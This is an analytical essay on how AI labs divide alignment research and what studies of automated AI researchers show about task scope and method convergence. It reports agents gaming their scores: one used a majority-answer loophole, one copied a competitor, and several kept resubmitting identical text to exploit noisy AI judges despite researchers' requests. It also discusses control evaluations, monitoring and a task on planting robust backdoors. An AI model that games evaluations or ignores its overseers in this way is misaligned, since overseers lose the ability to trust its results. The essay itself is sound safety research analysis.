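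The plan also includes safety cases, which OpenAI's 2023 list lacked. Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer could make: the model is incapable of severe harm, people would notice and stop the harm, training gave the model the right incentives, or researchers understand the model well enough to certify it. They expect the argument from incapability to stop working soon and think the argument from understanding is far off. Control evaluations, in which a red team makes a model try to cause harm and watches how far it gets, would support the argument that people would stop the harm. The incentives argument is difficult because nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations a model will meet.

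### Automation as an accelerator

Google DeepMind also expects to use AI for safety research, but automation has a smaller role in its plan than in OpenAI's. Shah and colleagues contrast the two plans, describing automation as a way to speed up alignment research, "rather than as the primary aim to which we should aspire". They consider their approach closest to Anthropic's 2023 post, with more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security.

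Google DeepMind gives the same reason as Anthropic for using AI, that safety work would otherwise fall behind. It adds that if automated research speeds itself up, people would have very little time to notice a new risk and respond.

They also assume that AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. This is their answer to the worry about missing problems. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can test the plan on each one and discover wrong assumptions before they become disastrous. But the assumption ties progress to computing power and research effort, not to time, so several generations could still arrive in quick succession. Someone would have to look for the new problem during that time, and the plan does not assign this to anyone in particular.

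The Shah paper acknowledges that a stronger plan would cover the possibility that automated researchers develop and implement future safety measures. Its division of the research was therefore not designed with such researchers in mind, though Google DeepMind may use it for them. Arb Research lists a Google DeepMind team for automated alignment research, and at the end of 2025 Arb named the Shah paper as the company's public alignment agenda.

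### The headings side by side

The rows of this table are the three steps of OpenAI's 2023 plan, plus a row for everything else.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 recommendations | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Scalable oversight; generalization | Scalable oversight; process-oriented learning | Scalable oversight | Amplified oversight; guiding model behaviour; robust training |
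| Validation | Robustness; automated interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability; understanding generalization | Evaluating capabilities; evaluating alignment; understanding model cognition | Interpretability |
| Stress testing | Adversarial testing | Testing for dangerous failure modes | Adversarial robustness | Alignment stress tests; control evaluations |
| Other | None | Societal impacts and evaluations | AI control; unlearning; governance of many agents | Monitoring; security; uncertainty; safer design patterns; safety cases |

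Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sort their own work this way, so some placements are debatable. For example, adversarial robustness mostly concerns outsiders attacking a finished product, while OpenAI's adversarial testing checked the alignment procedure. The lists overlap most on training, where each includes some way for AI to help people supervise AI. The biggest additions after 2023 are methods for limiting the damage a misaligned model could do.

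Google DeepMind's alignment stress tests are the closest thing in the table to a search for missing problems. A red team picks an assumption in the alignment plan and tries to show that it is false. In principle, the team could test the assumption that mistakes are too unlikely to worry about, or that the four risk areas cover what matters. When discussing misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to avoid shared blind spots. But a red team that only tests how well the listed methods work would not add anything to the list.

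### What the labs published from 2022 to 2024

A lab's plans may not match what its researchers do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) compares the three labs by their publications. It covers 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, and assigns each paper to the best-fitting of eleven categories.

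Of the 80 papers, 31 were on enhancing human feedback, a category that includes scalable oversight, and 19 were on mechanistic interpretability. Another 10 were on robustness, and 9 were on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. These four categories made up 86% of the papers. The other 11 papers were on power-seeking (3), honesty (3), safety by design (2), unlearning (2) and model organisms (1), and none of the 80 were on control or multi-agent safety.

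The largest gap between plans and output was in model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named them as a research area in 2023, yet the count included only one paper on them. Timing may be part of the reason, because the sample ended a year after OpenAI announced its plan.

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is misleading. Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its researchers had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for traits such as cooperation among AI agents. The work fell outside the sample for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right search terms. Delaney and colleagues mention these omissions and add that companies may keep some safety research private.

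They based their categories partly on earlier research agendas from across the field and on consultation with experts, which is why the list included multi-agent safety and control. If they had sorted the 80 papers only into groups the papers suggested, they would have had no empty category to report, and neither gap would have appeared. An agent that learns what alignment research is from its own lab's papers would likewise miss the problems those papers leave out.

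Delaney and colleagues also asked whether companies had reasons to fill the gaps, considering reputation, regulation and whether the research would make products more useful. They expected companies to keep doing little research in three areas. Research on model organisms could attract bad publicity, and a company that demonstrates a fault in its own model may be easier to sue. When several companies' AI systems cause harm together, it is hard to assign blame, so no single company has much reason to work on multi-agent safety. Research on safety by design looks for alternatives to current methods of building AI, which takes a long time and does little for current products.

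Two years later, Delaney and colleagues' forecast looks wrong about model organisms, at least at Anthropic, where they are now an area of the fellows program. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic might be an exception. They correctly expected more work on control, which became Google DeepMind's second line of defence. Multi-agent safety and safety by design are still marginal in the labs' plans. Anthropic puts multi-agent safety in its miscellaneous category, and much of safety by design is outside Google DeepMind's plan.

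### What later counts show

Arb Research's review covers the whole field from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. Arb spent about two hours on each entry. The review lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI, but these are selected examples, so they can't be compared with the 80 papers in the earlier count. Going by their titles, at least three of Google DeepMind's 14 are on interpretability and two are on whether people can monitor a model through its written reasoning, while none is about groups of AI systems working together. The review also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, not counting AI agents.

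The review contains about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, according to its *Methodology* page. The page attributes the increase to a harder search and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. That growth alone would have brought the total to only about 360, so most of the increase probably came from searching harder. A newer survey that lists more work in an area may therefore not show that the area is growing.

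Evaluation is now a large part of the field. The Shallow Review's *Evals* page counts 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on whether AI can act autonomously and 11 on whether models understand their own situation. The reviewers also guessed which core alignment problems each research agenda would help with if it succeeded. Their *Orthodox Problems* page lists 24 agendas under specifying human values and 6 under corrigibility, which is getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown. These counts show which problems researchers are working on, but they are little evidence of how close anyone is to a solution.

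Arb Research admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so their study would also miss problems that researchers have noticed but can't yet turn into a publishable result.

The reviewers change their categories from year to year. In 2025 they replaced their main split, between controlling models and understanding them, with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. They also added a section for research that starts from multi-agent systems. In an informal attempt, they had 2025 models revise the categories to fit the papers they had collected. They report that the results "weren't very good", without saying what went wrong, and they ended up revising the categories themselves.

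## How does a list of research areas become a set of tasks for agents?

Before agents can work on a research area such as "scalable oversight", people have to give it to a team, and the team has to pick a question. Someone then has to find a measure of progress, build a test bed (the models and data for the experiments) and write a briefing for the agents. Some problems are excluded at each step, usually for a sensible practical reason.

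Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) documents most of these steps. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small, openly available models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate because the study included only well-characterized failures.

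### From an area to a question

A research area that no team takes up doesn't become a set of tasks for agents. That could happen to the structural risks that Google DeepMind's plan leaves out. The August study came out of Anthropic's fellows program, so a problem that no mentor pitches is unlikely to become a task for agents.

Chen and colleagues asked whether agents could retrain a model to reduce a known failure while largely preserving its general abilities. They gave three reasons for choosing this question. Public benchmarks already measure many such failures, a shortage of human researchers' time holds back progress on them, and the work is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a fix works, rather than open-ended human judgement. They gave scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows when people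 can't check the answer) as examples of problems without this advantage. Their choice of question therefore excluded scalable oversight, which is on all three labs' lists.

An earlier Anthropic experiment, with two of the same researchers, had given agents one part of that area, weak-to-strong supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April) turned that problem into three yes-or-no classification tasks on chat preferences, maths solutions and code. The agents found ways to solve the maths and code tasks without using the weak model's supervision, so the researchers had them optimize only on the chat task.

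The researchers chose a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a student with about 4 billion. The student had to be substantially better than the teacher, the teacher had to beat random guessing, and both had to be small enough that each training run took under two hours.

Wen and colleagues turned scalable oversight into the task of training a 4-billion-parameter model to judge chat replies using a smaller model's labels. This task has a score, and they hoped that a general solution would also help with problems that don't. But the task covers only part of scalable oversight. It does not cover how a person could check a long research report, for example.

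### The measure and the test bed

In the August study, agents tried to raise a score based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

(new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training and 1 is a perfect score. On RAGTruth, a test of whether a model invents claims that its source doesn't support, the baseline was 0.577. A method that raised it to about 0.79 would close half of the gap.

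Each failure had three to five such benchmarks, and the overall score was their geometric mean (multiply the *n* results together and take the *n*th root). If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its score is zero. This stops agents from improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others, but it also means that a failure needs several good benchmarks before an agent can work on it. The researchers also wanted a benchmark hidden from the agents, although they sometimes made one by splitting an existing benchmark in two.

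Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and plausible for a deployed model. They paired a failure with a model only if every safety benchmark for that failure had a baseline above 0.05 and below 0.9 and at least 25 samples that could be scored. They also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark by hand, and applied four more rules. The right-hand column below is an inference from the rules, not a record of problems the researchers rejected.

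| Rule | Problems likely to fail it |
|---|---|
| Widely studied, and plausible for a deployed model | Newly discovered failures; failures of a whole group of agents |
| Baseline below 0.9 | Harmful acts that small models are too weak to attempt; very rare failures |
| Baseline above 0.05 | Good behaviour that requires a skill the model lacks |
| At least 25 scorable samples | Failures that take a large simulation to observe even once |
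| Accurate labels | Questions on which experts disagree about the right answer |
| Differs from the other benchmarks for the same failure | Failures that researchers know how to test in only one way |
| Brings out the behaviour itself, not confusion about the test | Failures that appear only when a model thinks nobody is testing it |
| Takes no more than about 30 minutes to run | Failures that develop over days of work |

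The upper baseline limit exists because a model that already scores above 0.9 has little room to improve, and the lower one because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks some ability. The upper limit may also exclude serious problems. A higher score means safer behaviour, so a model too weak to plan sabotage will look almost perfectly safe on a sabotage test. The agents retrained models with only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the limit could exclude a failure that would be dangerous in a much stronger model.

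Rare failures pose the same difficulty. The selected benchmarks had about 200 examples on average. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, there is about a 98% chance that it will pass all 200, and the benchmark will then show nothing to fix.

The minimum of 25 samples guards against mistaking luck for progress. If a model's true score on yes-or-no questions is 50%, its score on a 25-question test will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3.5 on a 200-question test. Agents that try around 150 methods on a noisy test will probably find some that look good by chance.

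Whether a problem passes these rules also depends on the model. As models improve, their scores on an old benchmark can rise above 0.9 while the failure it tests for continues in situations it doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will have to choose benchmarks again for more capable models.

These rules are reasonable for an experiment on whether agents can do this kind of research, since a noisy or mislabelled test would show very little. They would be a bad way to decide which alignment problems agents should work on at all, because they favor problems people can already measure well, regardless of how much harm those problems could do.

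Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a measure with fewer requirements. In this automated audit, one AI model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test, and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. For each failure, the researchers supplied a description of the behaviour and a scoring guide from 1 to 10. Petri was a final check in most of the study, but in some runs on larger models, agents tried to improve the Petri score. This kind of scoring does not require a public dataset, so the process can be used on newer problems. But someone still has to notice and describe the behaviour, and it has to appear in a conversation that the judge can read.

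### What the agents receive

Each run in the August study began with a literature survey. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for general safety-training methods, methods for the particular failure, work on the failure's causes and measurement, and recent related work. They wrote an entry on each method with enough detail for another agent to reproduce it.

A literature survey suits a failure like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which many papers cover. For a problem that nobody has written about, a survey would find little, or it would find methods for the most similar problem that people have written about, and an agent might then work on that problem instead. Before testing a method, each agent also had to write a short paper about it that cited at least five earlier works, which is harder in a new field.

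Each briefing for the agents had five parts. The hallucination briefing, for example, defined the failure as making claims that a source does not support. It explained the scoring and listed each benchmark with the model's current score and a hint for improving it. It warned that the result would be tested again on a hidden benchmark. It also set hard rules: no benchmark data, no training data copied from a stronger model, one submitted model per round, and a limit on computing power.

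Agents could choose almost any training method and build their own data within the rules, but the briefing did not invite them to propose a different goal. An agent that thought the definition of hallucination left out the most dangerous cases could say so on the forum it shared with the other agents, but doing so would not improve its score.

Agents make some decisions about scope within a task. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a seemingly well-defined task such as automated red teaming, in which agents try to provoke bad behaviour, involves judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what happened. An agent with an open-ended brief could therefore look for behaviours that its human supervisors had not listed. In the August study, however, the researchers had already made the most important of these choices.

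### When agents speed up some areas more than others

Even if agents could work on every area, they would not speed up each one equally. Suppose a lab has 100 alignment researchers, with 25 in each of four areas, and each researcher produces one unit of work per year. The lab then gives everyone agents, which multiply output by 10 in areas A and B and by 2 in area C, but don't increase it in area D.

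| Area | Speed-up | Output with 25 people in each area | Share | Output after 20 people move to D | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 250 | 43% | 150 (15 people) | 38% |
| B | 10 | 250 | 43% | 150 (15 people) | 38% |
| C | 2 | 50 | 9% | 50 (25 people) | 13% |
| D | 1 | 25 | 4% | 45 (45 people) | 11% |

Before the agents arrived, each area produced a quarter of the lab's output. Afterwards, A and B each produced about 43% and D about 4%, although nobody had changed the lab's priorities.

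The lab could respond by reassigning people. Moving ten researchers each from A and B to D raises D's output by 80%, from 25 to 45. But total output falls by 31%, from 575 to 395, because each person who moves produces one unit of work instead of ten. To get equal output from all four areas, the lab would need about 59 people in D, 29 in C and 6 each in A and B, and its total output would fall to about 235.

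A manager who looked only at total output would instead move all 25 people from D to A, raising the total to 800 and leaving nobody in D. This would be a mistake if another result in D is worth much more than the 250th result in A, which is plausible if A is crowded and D is neglected. The manager can't determine this by counting results. Deciding what a result is worth is a fuzzy task and part of steering a body of research.

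D's falling share does no harm by itself, but agents may also speed up the development of new models. If the time between model generations halves, D's researchers will finish half as much work before each new model arrives.

The multipliers are made up, but there is some evidence that real speed-ups are uneven. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic called its figures for computing power spent on safety conservative, and called computing power an imperfect measure, partly because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Outside alignment, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) used 207,000 research sessions to study why Claude is used more for some scientific tasks than others, though more use doesn't always mean a larger speed-up.

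Cost is another reason to choose the same areas. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 per hour to run, excluding the computing power for its experiments, compared with the $150 per hour they paid human researchers. A lab with a fixed budget could therefore get much more research done in areas where agents are useful.

Wen and colleagues, like Leike, hope that automation will free people to work on areas like D. But they also expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become designing evaluations that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws in them. Chen and colleagues likewise propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. People may therefore spend the time they save in A and B on evaluations and methods in those areas instead of moving to D.

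### How agents' output shapes later work

Agents' work can also influence what later agents do, as it already did within each run of the August study. Agents could add entries to the literature survey, read each other's results on the forum, and build on code from the leaderboard, which ranked methods by score. This saved them from duplicating work, but more and more of what they read was about the failure and benchmarks they had started with.

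Later projects can also reuse existing code and test environments, since both Anthropic teams released theirs. Researchers can therefore start quickly on sycophancy or weak-to-strong supervision, but would have to build their own test bed for most other problems.

Selecting problems that are already widely studied could widen the gap between them and the rest. The August study chose ten widely studied failures, and its agents then produced 1,601 methods for them, each with its own short paper. If a later team selects problems the same way, those ten will look even more suitable, and the problems left out of the first round will have fallen further behind in the literature.

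Wen and colleagues suggest using agents' logs to train future automated alignment researchers. The logs include failed ideas, which human researchers usually don't publish, so others could also search them to avoid repeating the same failures. This would probably make later agents better at the problems in the logs. It would not help them much with problems that no earlier agent had worked on, and it might make familiar problems seem like the whole field.

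Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights, training and data may produce more correlated research than people do. They are mainly concerned with shared errors, but the argument also applies to omissions. Human researchers differ in training and interests, so one may notice a problem that another misses. Copies of one agent are more likely to miss the same problems.

The effect could be weaker than this suggests. Wen and colleagues proposed training on logs as future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether such training would narrow what later agents study. A lab could select logs to broaden its agents' experience, for example by including work that began with an unfamiliar problem. And if agents come to invent new methods and measures, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, those agents might add problems to the list that people had missed.

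### What public documents can show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish lists of the problems they assign to agents, so outsiders have to rely on research plans, published experiments and company-wide totals. A problem may appear in a plan, in a published experiment with agents, in both, or in neither.

If a lab names a problem in a plan, that doesn't mean that any agent is working on it. Google DeepMind included amplified oversight in its plan, for example, but didn't write the plan to divide work among automated researchers.

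A published experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that agents worked on some version of the problem. Deception and sycophancy have this kind of evidence, since both were among the ten failures in the August study. But the version they worked on may be narrow, as with weak-to-strong supervision, and the lab may have stopped the work when the experiment ended.

A problem found in neither place is the most likely to have no automated researcher, but this is an inference from public documents. Labs may keep some safety research private, and outsiders can't see most of what their agents do. The April experiment used teams of nine agents, and the August study's main runs used five per failure. Mint reported about 30,000 agents at work inside Anthropic in August. Most of those may have had nothing to do with alignment, but even a small fraction would greatly outnumber the agents in the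 published studies.

More direct evidence may become available. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. The evaluators could check which problems Anthropic's agents are working on, but the public would learn the answer only if the evaluators did check and Anthropic let them publish their findings.

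## Do automated researchers stay within the areas and methods they are given?

In published experiments, agents have mostly kept to the problem people gave them, but without guidance they have tended to settle on a few familiar methods. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's April and August studies, which tracked the agents' scores and how varied their ideas were.

### Nine agents on one problem

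In April, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision. The agents worked a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, which means their student model did almost as well as it would have with correct labels.

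The agents could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test data. The same methods might score below 0.97 on new chat data.

The agents also found loopholes. Anthropic reports that one agent on the maths task noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The agent had abandoned the problem the researchers cared about, but only to raise its score, and the researchers disqualified entries like this.

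The legitimate methods varied a good deal, but all of them were ways to get the most out of this student using this teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues describe five, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One trains only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representations. Another estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and adjusts the label to match. The researchers had expected many of the agents' directions to fail.

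### How the researchers measured variety

Wen and colleagues were concerned about what they call entropy collapse, in which parallel agents converge on the same few ideas. To track it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. These included self-training (the student learns from its own predictions), data filtering, and methods that use the model's internals. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the distribution across the agents still working:

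H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents whose current idea belongs to family i. If all nine agents are in one family, the entropy is 0 bits. If each is in a different family, it is 3.17 bits, the most that nine agents can reach. If six are working on self-training and the other three are in three different families, it is about 1.45 bits.

The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on one team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, while the other team got no direction. The undirected agents soon converged on a few kinds of methods, especially self-training. The directed agents kept using a wider range of methods, improved faster and ended with better results.

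The undirected team still reached a PGR of just under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. Its improvement over that baseline was up to about 60% of the directed team's. There was only one team of each kind, and the nine agents in a team were not independent trials because they read each other's findings, so some of the difference between the teams could be luck.

The entropy figure also depends on how the families are defined. Two agents with quite different ideas can both be doing self-training. All the named families are approaches to weak-to-strong supervision, so an agent that prioritized a different problem would have counted as "other" or not at all.

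### Hints, workflows and ready-made ideas

During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did better with no prescribed steps than with a fixed workflow, in which they proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a small test, did the full training and analysed the results. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents without the workflow ran a quick experiment first, whereas those following it went straight on to full training.

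The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which led to much lower scores. The pool was heavily skewed towards certain directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power. These findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

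A heading such as "interpretability" is about as vague as the hints that helped, so a lab that gives agents different headings from its list might get more varied work than if it let them all choose for themselves. The inherited division could broaden automated research in this way, but only within the areas on the list.

### Uneven transfer

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from the chat task and applied them to maths and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That idea relied on the strong model's unaided answers, which were much weaker on code.

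The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. They suspect they drew out Sonnet 4's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The test therefore shows little about how the 0.97 method would have done.

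The researchers concluded that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. An agent can thus stay within a narrower space than its assigned area. If it is assigned scalable oversight, for example, what it learns may apply mainly to one pair of models and one dataset.

### 1,601 methods for ten failures

In the August study, a team of five agents had up to 48 hours to work on each of ten failures. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

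On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans wrote down an idea but could not test and improve it, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

In a smaller test closer to the plan of having one model align its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. In this test, the agent could only write training data, not propose new training methods.

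The agents' ideas for each failure were much alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute both the similarity within each failure and the difference between failures to the dominant literature on each one.

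When working on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate good answers) and switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it was doing better.

The convergence also looks weaker under finer categories. When Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into seven to ten families specific to each failure, variety stayed at roughly half its possible maximum and drifted down slightly. Most teams eventually settled on one mechanism, but those working on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. Across the ten failures, broader exploration was not associated with higher scores.

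The agents' results depended heavily on which methods people allowed. In a separate test on sycophancy, the researchers limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning, and the agents' best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 26.4% without the limit. Allowing one more training objective, which keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, raised this to 18.7%. The agents started using this objective immediately, and it appeared in 84% of the methods that preserved the model's general abilities.

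### The survey, the human ideas and the novelty filter

If the literature leads agents to the same methods, the survey that every team reads first is a plausible cause. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' harness one at a time on the sycophancy task and compared the best result among the first 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Survey, shared forum and internet | 23.3% |
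| Survey and internet, no shared forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and shared forum, no internet | 29.4% |
| Shared forum only | 20.7% |

Leaving out the survey lowered the result from 29.4% to 20.7% in the two runs without internet access, which are the fair comparison. But each result comes from a single run, and the researchers say that repeating a run can change the result by more than these gaps. That noise probably explains why the full setup scored lower than the same setup without internet access. The test recorded only scores, so it can't show whether agents without a survey would have had more varied ideas.

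The researchers tested whether human direction helped by comparing 30 runs that started from a human-written idea with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

A further test on jailbreaks compared three types of team, with seven teams of each. Some teams got no human idea, some got one idea that all five agents shared, and some got a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more varied methods, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for those sharing an idea, but the difference vanished within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, which is about what you get when ten of every eleven methods belong to one family. The agents moved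 away from the directions they started from and converged on similar methods.

The human ideas may not have differed much from what the agents would have tried anyway. AI judges rated their novelty at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the answer it gives when nobody is pressuring it. These similarities fit Bowkis and colleagues' warning that human researchers share biases too.

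In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues then forced the agents away from familiar ideas by letting them train a model only if an AI judge rated their method as sufficiently surprising. The winning methods' novelty rose to 64 and 66. On sycophancy, the novel method beat the earlier run on the benchmark the agents were working to improve, but it did worse in Petri, the automated audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, it matched the earlier benchmark score and was far safer in the audit.

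### Why did directions help in April and not in August?

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision, where tuned methods from earlier papers scored poorly | Well-studied failures with published fixes |
| Model running the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Shared literature survey | None reported | Yes |
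| Kind of direction | A vague hint | A full method written by a human researcher |
| Comparison | One team with hints, one without | 30 runs against 30, and seven teams of each type on jailbreaks |

The harm from agents converging on one method may depend mostly on the problem. Little is lost if the literature already contains a good method, but agents are more useful searching in different places when the known methods are poor. The August agents were willing to switch methods when another did better, which suggests that they were converging on something that worked.

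The survey could have drawn agents with different starting ideas back together. But agents can converge without a survey, as April's undirected agents did when they clustered in a few families. Those agents could still have known the literature from their training.

A newer model may be better at choosing its own direction. Chen and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But they did not run the older model on their tasks, and Wen and colleagues' experiment predates the newer model.

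The April hints named a general approach, while the August hints were complete methods that agents had to implement first. Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas worked worse than vague ones, and the August teams received no vague hints, so the August result does not contradict theirs.

Giving agents different starting points does not always help. In the jailbreak test, which held the problem, the model and the survey constant, five different starting ideas did no better than one or none. It is unclear from this test which of these constants is responsible for the lack of improvement, or whether the April result was partly luck.

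More experiments could distinguish between the explanations, and some would be cheap. At about $4 per agent-hour, running a team of five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, excluding computing power for experiments. On the same basis, repeating the jailbreak test without a survey, with seven teams given five ideas and seven given none, would cost around $13,000. Running the newer model on the April problem, again with seven teams of each kind, would cost about $250,000 at April's prices.

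### Choosing a method and choosing a problem

Both studies fixed the problem and let the method vary, so they are good evidence that agents largely take their methods from the literature unless something pushes them toward other methods. Neither tested whether an agent would raise a problem that nobody had given it.

Agents could get better at inventing methods without getting better at finding new problems. April's directed team kept its methods varied for the whole run but worked only on weak-to-strong supervision. The novelty filter had the same limit, because the judge rated how surprising a training method was while the failure to be fixed stayed the same. A lab could use either approach to make its agents far more inventive and still have nobody working on a problem missing from its list.

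Nor does an agent's silence about other problems show that it can't see them, since raising one would not have improved its score.

### When agents made their own measure

Agents came closest to redefining their task in one of three case studies by Arcadia Impact, an organization with an alignment research team. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings, which a hidden evaluation scored and ranked. The researchers also paused to ask agents what they were trying to do, and an AI judge rated how closely each agent's answer and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

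One task was to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training of the model. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests for themselves and used them to find a method that worked. A rerun with one fewer agent went much the same way.

Arcadia Impact calls this by far its most successful run, and suggests that without a score to maximize, the agents could pursue the purpose of the task. That is plausible, but the evidence is one task run twice, and the agents may have done well because the task suited them. They also changed only the measure, and were still working on robust backdoors as instructed.

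In another run, agents had to teach a model made-up concepts, such as one linking the colour red, dogs and triangles. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in the hope of a lucky score.

The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents worked out that the judges' scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers asked them to try new things, changed the scoring weights and supplied a better draft, but the agents went back to resubmitting each time. Arcadia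 Impact notes that asking for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this behaviour by suggesting that misrepresentation was acceptable.

When the researchers reran this task with a different Claude model, a different number of agents and more time, the agents again resubmitted identical text. Both sets of agents also came up with the same unusual evidence, the share of contributions to a popular evaluation tool that Claude had written, although nobody had suggested it. Rerunning a task, even with another model from the same developer, may therefore add little variety.

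Anthropic's August study contains a more controlled example of agents improving a score without much reducing the failure it was meant to measure. One team of agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not worked on, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

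### Agents that write their own questions

Other researchers have given agents more say over what to investigate. *Pro² Agent* (2026), by researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University, starts from the observation that agents which only keep improving their code can get stuck on the wrong kind of solution. Their agent keeps a list of obstacles to success and possible solutions, and runs experiments to find out which obstacles matter. This could help an agent find, for example, that the obstacle is the training data rather than the training method. But the agent only looks for obstacles to a task that someone else has set.

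In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person describes a research area in one or two sentences, and the agent writes candidate questions and picks one without human help. Given the area of societal problems that researchers can study with public data, the system produced 77 candidate questions across nine fields. Earlier systems left less to the agent. The AI Scientist, for instance, worked "within a user-specified machine learning research subfield".

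Over 13 development runs, the topics of both the candidate questions and the final papers shifted substantially when the short description of the area changed. The researchers were still developing the system, so other changes may have contributed. If the effect is real, a small change in how a lab words an area could redirect a lot of automated research, even when the agents choose every question themselves.

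The system's instructions also steer agents away from certain questions, including those with no public ground truth. This makes sense for a system that must produce checkable papers, but in alignment it would exclude many of the fuzzy questions.

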